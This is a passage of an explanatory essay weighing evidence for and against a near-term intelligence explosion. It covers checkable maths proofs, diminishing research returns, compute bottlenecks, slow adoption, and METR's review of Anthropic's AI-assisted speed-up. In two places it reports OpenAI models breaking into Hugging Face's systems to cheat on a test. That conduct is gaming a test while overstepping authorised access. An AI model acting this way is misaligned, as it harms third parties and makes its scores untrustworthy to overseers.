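| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | Anthropic and OpenAI separately, November | Two rival claims |

The Navier–Stokes entry follows Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. Bauschard lists Google's papers and the VP claims. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis, hasn't decided whether to pay. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

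The proof surprised nearly everyone. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026.

It is less clear how much Claude did alone. Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, told Gulf News that the exchange showed AI working "more like a tool". Google, by contrast, says its six papers needed no human involvement after the first prompt, but nobody outside the company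 had checked them.

These results make it untenable to claim that generative models can't produce new mathematical knowledge. Marcus could still argue that the proof doesn't count for the discovery task, which requires little or no human involvement, because Alpöge contributed to it. The other mathematical task, turning written proofs into code, looks much closer to done than it did when he counted.

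### Checkable and open-ended work

*Understanding AI* suggests that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding, because its ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

One reason to expect this is that developers train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, at a rate of millions a day. A program can't score wedding plans this way, because judging a plan requires holding the wedding, and even then the guests may disagree about how well it went.

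Checking also helps after training. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of solving the problem at least once, and a perfect checker will then identify a correct answer. Without a checker, somebody has to pick out a correct answer from among about 495 wrong ones, many of which will look convincing.

Alpöge's proof shows how much can depend on the checker, because without Lean, mathematicians might have ignored a correct proof of their most famous problem. He also posted an informal outline of the argument, but one expert told Quanta Magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

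Two other results from the same week had no such checker. Bauschard describes a Stanford physicist who developed a theory of quantum gravity over months of work with Astra, and a historian who used an OpenAI model to identify, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. Both results may be right, but a theory of quantum gravity can be consistent without describing our universe, and the artist is no longer alive to confirm the attribution. Results like these show that people now use AI on open-ended questions, but not how often its answers are correct.

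Believers in an intelligence explosion can reply that AI research is more like mathematics than wedding planning, because its results can be measured. Researchers can test whether a new training method lowers the loss or a program runs faster. If most of the work of improving AI can be scored this way, its remaining weaknesses in screenwriting and housework don't matter much. Redwood Research estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check. This partly supports the reply, since it shows how much easy checking helps, but it also suggests that AI could be much less capable on research questions that are hard to check.

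Some results in AI research are harder to check than a mathematical proof. Lean checked Alpöge's proof in a day, but a training method that works on small models may fail on large ones, and finding out can take weeks and very expensive computing. Scores can also be misleading. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, which could have given them a good score without the ability the test was supposed to measure. Researchers also have to decide which measurements matter, and they can't use a benchmark to do that.

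AI could take over the checkable part of research and leave the rest to people. Progress would then speed up until it had to wait for their judgment. How long the speedup lasted would depend partly on whether researchers could find quick tests for questions that now need judgment. Mathematicians did something similar with Lean and Mathlib, but these took years to build, even though mathematics already had agreed rules for what counts as a proof.

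## The view that limits will keep change gradual

Some philosophers and economists would not expect a singularity soon even if AI acquired the judgment it still seems to lack. Some of them dispute Good's intelligence explosion itself. They think each improvement in AI will be harder to find than the last, so progress would slow even in a laboratory full of brilliant machines. Others think companies and governments can absorb a new technology only gradually, however good it is, which would slow the effects of an explosion on everyone outside the laboratories.

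### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the explosive growth that is supposed to follow. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim like this needs far better evidence than anyone has given. He gives four other reasons for doubt: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical limits constrain growth, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

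He also points out that accelerating growth can badly mislead forecasters. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model extended the curve to an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. The best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because the industry put about eighteen times as much effort into it. US regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty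 lies in the problems themselves, so handing them to machines won't remove it.

The semiconductor figures also support the opposing view. Over 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21 times, while the eighteenfold increase in research effort amounts to only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings in the number of transistors. If the chips had done the research, and doubling the transistors had doubled the amount of research, progress would have accelerated enormously despite the falling productivity. In the feedback-loop equation, β can be well above zero and still be smaller than λ.

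Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders of the singularity build diminishing returns into their models, but he replies that even a small decline becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement. The equation already includes that compounding, so his reply works only if returns diminish faster than the equation assumes. That could happen, especially near a physical limit.

His point about intelligence and computing power depends on how one measures intelligence. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so linear gains in ratings are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a more capable system would be at AI research.

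Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves had made a similar case against Kurzweil in 2011. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they described a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more they find there is to learn. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argued that to get the software for human-level AI, people would have to either understand the brain in detail, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. He thought none of these would happen by 2045.

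Language models took the third route and largely avoided the brain's complexity. But AI systems are also becoming more complicated, so the brake could still apply to them. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* makes this argument, predicting that as laboratories assign more agents and computing power to a problem, more of the work will be wasted or repeated.

### What more research effort achieves in AI

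The return to research, λ/β in the feedback-loop equation, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by comparing the growth rates of the two. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year, which means that efficiency has roughly tripled annually. Laboratory staff have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold, so the paper assumes that research effort has tripled annually too. That gives a return of about 1, which is the boundary between acceleration and slowdown in the simplest version of the loop.

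The simplest version assumes that AI does all the research. To study the present, when people still do much of it, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Past trends suggest that software must become about 15% more efficient to raise the index by one point. Each extra point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain an acceleration without more staff or computing power.

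Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. In Yudkowsky's chain of improvements, this means k is about 0.6, so the chain dies out after one improvement has grown to a total of about two and a half, including the original. They add that the gain has been rising.

The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast software has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table changes only that rate and keeps the other assumptions the same.

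| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| First stage of training | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, the observed 9% would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may have recently grown much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies don't publish how they divide their research spending, so outsiders can't calculate the return precisely.

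In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two members of the team call their calculation very loose. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might not last, find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". They wrote this before METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

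A real acceleration could also be brief. If a program already uses half of a chip's maximum capacity, AI can at most make it twice as fast. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but can reach only the lower branches. A new agent might produce a burst of discoveries and then leave people with the hard ones. A sudden speed-up is therefore weaker evidence of an explosion than it looks, unless each new generation of agents can make harder discoveries than the last.

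### Computing power for experiments

Even artificial researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If research needs labor and experiments in fairly fixed proportions, adding artificial labor will soon stop helping. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plentiful labor can make up for scarce computing, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits research output.

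Suppose the two inputs start out equally important, and AI multiplies research labor while computing for experiments stays fixed. The standard formula gives these increases in effective research effort:

| σ | 100 times the labor | 10,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |

In the last row, even infinitely many researchers could only double the effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

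They tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these data give a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labor and computing substitute for each other easily.

But the companies' largest models also grew, so an experiment close to that scale needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that additional labor is useless without more experiments. The same data can therefore support or count against an explosion, depending on which measure they use.

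The data are also poor. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training models, every year. They took this ratio from a press report on OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would distort σ only if the real ratio changed over time, and the second result is more vulnerable to this error.

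The main reply is *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by Eth and Davidson (2025). They think the historical returns to AI research are high enough for the loop to overcome diminishing returns without new chips. On the bottleneck, they argue that better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more of them.

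Whitfill and Wu's model contains an answer to this. If software becomes twice as efficient, each experiment at today's scale needs half as much computing power, but the best model a company can train also becomes more powerful. Researchers need bigger experiments to test ideas at the new frontier, and they can run no more of these than before. Much therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough to show what will work in a large model. If AI becomes better than people at predicting this from small tests, the shortage of computing power eases.

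*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model that separates two effects of better software: each chip does more research, and fewer tasks still need people. The model by design leaves out any shortage of computing for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute.

Not everyone who believes in the software loop expects it to run very far. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Their model includes a limit on how efficient software can become. Three years of progress in one would be dramatic, but someone who thinks superintelligence needs ten years of progress at the recent pace could accept the 60% estimate and still not expect superintelligence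 within that year.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They call AI "normal" because they think people can remain in control of it and its effects will spread only as fast as institutions change.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate steps. A laboratory can release a better model overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it must test it, train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had reorganized their buildings and working methods to suit the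 motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

Steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster a whole process can become. Suppose a company takes 100 days to launch a product, 80 of them for design, programming and documents, and 20 for legal approval and trials with customers. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and the rest stays the same, the launch takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did the first part instantly, the launch would be only five times faster.

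The company then has a strong reason to work on the other 20 days, which now make up 71% of the total. If it also made half of that work ten times faster, the launch would take 19 days. Someone who expects rapid change can argue that AI will remove one bottleneck after another in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many of these delays exist for good reasons. A trial that lasts a month because customers need a month to find the faults won't get shorter when the design improves.

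### Adoption and output so far

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that the share of people using generative AI for work is still rising toward 50% in some recent surveys but fell in another. American companies lead in adopting AI but expect only a slight increase in their use of it, whereas British, German and Australian companies expect to use it more.

Using AI doesn't always lead to measurable gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, which is less than half a percent a year.

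The national figures are harder to interpret. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He argues that companies have finished much of the costly reorganization a new technology requires and are starting to benefit. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on data centers may account for much of the economic growth behind his estimate. It also notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

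Productivity also rises when companies work their existing staff and machines harder. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure that removes this effect. Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* reports that, by this measure, labor productivity at the end of 2025 was only 0.2% higher than a year before. In October 2026, Messer still saw no AI boom in the productivity data, and expected none until companies stopped using AI mainly to cut costs and started building new things with it (*AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*).

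### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed a way to detect an approaching singularity in economic data. He defined a singularity as a boundary after which growth keeps accelerating because of advances in computing and AI. He thought the main question was how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labor. If the substitution is easy, cheap computing can drive growth on its own. If it isn't, whatever remains scarce limits growth. Whitfill and Wu asked much the same question about research.

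Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the 2021 version of his paper, takes his results to mean that it won't come before 2100. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks three of his six tests every month, along with some indicators of its own, and its *Tracking the economic singularity* gives the results for 1 July 2026.

| Nordhaus's test | What it would show | Latest result |
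|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labor | Growth no longer has to wait for workers | The lab doesn't track it, because reliable estimates are hard to maintain |
| Productivity growth rises | The economy gets more from the same inputs | Neutral: no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Income moves from workers to owners of machines | Strong evidence: a long upward trend continues |
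| Capital grows faster than output | Machines accumulate rapidly | The lab doesn't track it, because rapid automation could eventually lower the ratio |
| Information capital's share rises | Computers and software replace other capital | Mild for computing equipment, strong for software and research together |
| Productivity growth missing from official accounts rises | People benefit in ways that GDP omits | The lab has no regular data yet |

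Of the lab's twelve indicators, two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees "no decisive evidence". Total output and energy use are growing at about their historical rates. Real interest rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they would then save less. These rates are somewhat high but not exceptional.

The two strong results are weaker evidence than they sound. The lab compares each indicator with what it would expect if the trend had been flat since 2010, so a share that was already rising before ChatGPT can count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise. The lab chose this method because a persistent trend could be part of a slow transformation, but such a trend doesn't show that generative AI changed anything. Capital's share of income can also rise for other reasons, such as weaker competition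 between companies.

### Growth if AI advances quickly

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, calculate how different rates of AI progress would affect the American economy by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. Workers' share of income there falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five people in cognitive jobs is unemployed. The typical American adult they surveyed gave answers between these two scenarios, consistent with AI making GDP 8% higher by 2030.

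Korinek and colleagues present these as scenarios, without saying which is most likely. At 15% annual growth, the economy would double about every five years, compared with about every 35 years at 2%. That would be unprecedented for a rich country, but it would be a singularity in Nordhaus's sense only if the growth rate kept rising.

Some economists think growth would explode once machines can replace workers, because an economy could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output and more ideas. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculate that this could happen even if doubling the inputs an economy can produce for itself, such as machines and software, directly raised output by only 60%, because new ideas would make up the difference. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that this result requires "a few mammoth assumptions",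 including that new ideas fully offset the diminishing returns to everything else.

### Refutation or delay

Slow adoption is evidence against a singularity in Nordhaus's sense, because he defines it by economic growth. It is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which requires only that AI improve AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms, but not at most of the work that people pay for. GDP growth could then look ordinary while the explosion was well under way. Axios similarly says that an explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life.

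Adoption and the loop are still connected through money. Laboratories need revenue to buy chips, so disappointing sales could eventually leave the loop short of funding. So far, outside investors have paid for most of the laboratories' spending, so the loop can move faster than adoption for as long as investors stay confident. If they lose confidence, slow adoption could prevent an explosion that depends on more computing power, but it would do less to stop one that depends on software alone.

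Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparisons also assume that people must adapt their organizations to a new technology. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them, but an AI better than any manager or engineer could plan the reorganization itself, or help new companies replace those that refused to change. It would still need permission to run a hospital or build a power station, so some delay would remain.

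The need for permission limits AI systems only if they don't act without it. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not chosen to adopt them. If an intelligence explosion produced machines that pursued their own goals, as Christiano fears, companies' slowness to buy software would offer little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast therefore depends on people keeping control of AI as well as on institutions being slow.

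## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

People who expect an intelligence explosion by 2028 and people who expect decades of gradual change disagree partly about how much AI is speeding up AI research now. An explosion by 2028 is plausible if AI already makes that research much faster and each new model adds more speed than the last. It looks much less plausible if AI mainly saves programmers time typing code. Until November 2026, nearly all the evidence came from the AI companies.

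### What the companies count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its own software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company also reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out how an eightfold increase in code affects research productivity. Under every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. To illustrate, suppose a researcher's output is proportional to code^a × other work^(1−a), where a is the share of working time spent on code. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a, which is 2 if a third of the time goes into code and about 2.8 if half does.

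Kwa assumes that a line of code is still worth what it was before 2025. His conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, because AI models often write ten lines where a person would write five. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and he says that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led under 1% of its AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Rodriguez points out that people still supervised this work. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if people did the rest at their old pace. Any larger speed-up has to come mostly from AI's help with work that people still lead.

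Employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model in October said it made them around 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. That was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

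People can badly misjudge their own speed, as METR found in a 2025 trial. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's abstract. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it.

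The slowdown finding is out of date because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer models do speed developers up, but that its trial method had become unreliable. In a later METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondents thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR doubted that the increase was that large.

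METR and Anthropic had already disagreed over surveys. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI automating research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended larger staff surveys with better wording and finer answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning. Three months later, METR examined Anthropic's data directly.

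### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Four METR researchers worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the description of their access that Mowshowitz quotes, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how much computing power Anthropic used for training in different fields, and data on how efficient its algorithms had become. They also saw staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of code, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. They held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and met frequently with two employees whom METR considers the company's leading experts on measuring the speed-up. Anthropic refused a few of their requests.

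In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress.

uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, includes METR's own warning about this. Much of the hidden evidence allows several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to fit it together. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal.

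Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster. This argument is reasonable if the speed-up is real and dangerous, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public and has secrets worth protecting.

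### What "twice as fast" measures

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's plainer summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

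METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR offers this wider range as a judgement, although Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval. The narrower interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting a line to the scores, not the possibility that the scores measure the wrong thing. METR was comparing progress with the average over a longer period, although some newspapers wrote that it was twice as fast as "a year ago".

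In an index of this kind, a model's chance of success on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D. The usual formula is p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Each one-point rise in C multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same factor, so a point represents a change in those odds rather than a unit of intelligence. If a year of progress at the old rate multiplies the odds by 4, a year at twice that rate multiplies them by 16.

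| Score at the start | After a year at the old rate | After a year at twice the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% | 98.5% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Doubling the rate therefore makes a big difference on a hard test and very little on an easy one. This may help explain an oddity that METR mentions, according to Rodriguez. AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that defeated mathematicians for decades. METR therefore thinks the index sometimes understates the growth in AI's real-world abilities.

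The index can also overstate that growth because it covers tasks that are easy to mark. A model could improve twice as fast at those tasks while its judgement about which experiments to run improved no faster than before. The 1.9 figure also compares a single company with its own past.

Much of the estimate comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanied the model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these, which METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October.

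### Why METR attributes most of it to AI

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration in progress. Anthropic used more computing power than before, but its use had been growing all along, and that growth would have had to speed up to explain the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR doubts that they can explain why it has lasted.

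Timing is part of the case for AI as the cause. The scores begin to rise faster in about October 2025, roughly when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. The interviews also fit this explanation. One researcher told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks", and that this had led to very promising directions. From all the evidence, METR estimates that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number.

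METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the speedup in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. If progress has nonetheless held steady at 1.9 times the old rate, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. That could be a coincidence, or the rate may not have been steady. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too low.

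CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training a model. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, so recursive self-improvement is partial at present. METR saw early signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

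### Objections to the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the test scores support a smaller number. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is about 1.4 times as fast as before.

A jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points in the following year. If 5 of those 19 came from the unusual size of one model, the other 14 are 1.4 times the old rate. METR found that the growth of training compute didn't accelerate, but this doesn't fully rule out a jump. Computing power can grow steadily on average and still arrive in large steps, and a year that happens to include one will look fast.

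Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores are just the main part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a good reply for anyone who trusts METR's judgement, but everyone else can judge only the scores, and Ord's reading of them is at least as natural as METR's.

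METR repeated its calculation with other statistical methods, with other sets of tests, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a figure near 2, so it is unlikely that one odd test produced the result. The checks do little to address Ord's objection, because leaving out a model doesn't correct for the size of the others.

Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. It also concedes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result using public data, but said he ended up convinced by it.

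Critics quoted by Mother Jones ask whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for these reviews, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic has also offered six METR staff access similar to its employees'. These ties are reasons for caution, but METR's findings weren't especially convenient for Anthropic, as the company's own risk report shows.

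### Anthropic's line

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that its models had not reached its warning threshold of two years' progress in one year, and that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the statement was narrowly true, but METR concluded that the August report as a whole understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

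Anthropic's published estimates then rose from at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November review as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Soon afterwards, the company said the same in a filing for its share offering, based on its current pace and what it expected of its next models. Rodriguez reports that the company had said it was evaluating the implications, but not what it would do about them.

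A statement in a share prospectus deserves some weight, because investors can sue over false ones. But it doesn't independently confirm METR's result, because both rely on the same internal data. A company selling shares also has an incentive to say its product is improving quickly.

### Whether the whole industry has sped up

If AI assistance had doubled the pace at every leading company, public measures should show it by now. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability for acceleration. It fitted several curves to past data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises ever faster toward a fixed date, and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

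People invented the training methods that produced reasoning models, so AI progress can speed up sharply without AI doing the research. METR's comparison period, which begins in March 2024, already includes much of the acceleration from reasoning models, so they alone are a poor explanation for a second acceleration in October 2025, unless Anthropic was late to benefit from them.

Epoch's own index shows little sign of a second acceleration. The best score rose about 14 points a year from September 2024 to the start of September 2026. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose about 16 points a year, well short of double that rate.

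The forecaster Peter Wildeford offers one way to reconcile this with METR's finding. He argues that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included, because companies' internal models are more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders can't check this explanation. Anthropic could also have doubled its pace while the trend in the industry's best score barely changed, because a company that starts behind can improve quickly for some time before it sets a new record.

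The release of Mythos in the spring had already set off this argument. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Claude Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos only two months after that. He thought Anthropic might be starting an acceleration but that it was too early to tell. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the excitement by arguing that Mythos was close to the existing trend on Epoch's index. He also attributed much of the recent progress to conventional software around the models, such as programs that run and check their code. Such improvements still count as progress, and AI can help write this software, but the gains from it may be limited.

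Naam objects that the tests, even those of programming, favor problems tidier than ordinary work because their designers need tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure. That would help explain why AI handles only much shorter tasks in his data from OpenAI and Google.

Naam and METR could both be right about the present, because Naam is concerned with how long AI can work alone, whereas METR found that AI mostly helps people who stay in charge. A researcher who tests ten ideas a day instead of two gets a lot more done, even if the AI can't be trusted with a week-long project. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a modest factor of about 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 a little later. Naam's evidence matters more for what comes next, because AI can't replace the researchers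 until it can handle long, messy projects.

### One speed-up or a compounding one

A doubling in the pace of AI progress could be the start of an intelligence explosion or a one-time gain. METR's researchers had reasons to expect neither, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing computing power. They thought a clear acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some other input.

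For the same reason, a year of faster progress is more interesting than a month of it. If AI tools had doubled research effort once and then stopped improving, progress would have sped up, then slowed again as researchers used up the easier discoveries. To keep the pace doubled, effort has to keep growing faster than it did before, and AI assistants that improve with each new model could supply that growth. But a one-time doubling could also have sustained the faster pace for a year if there were enough easy discoveries left.

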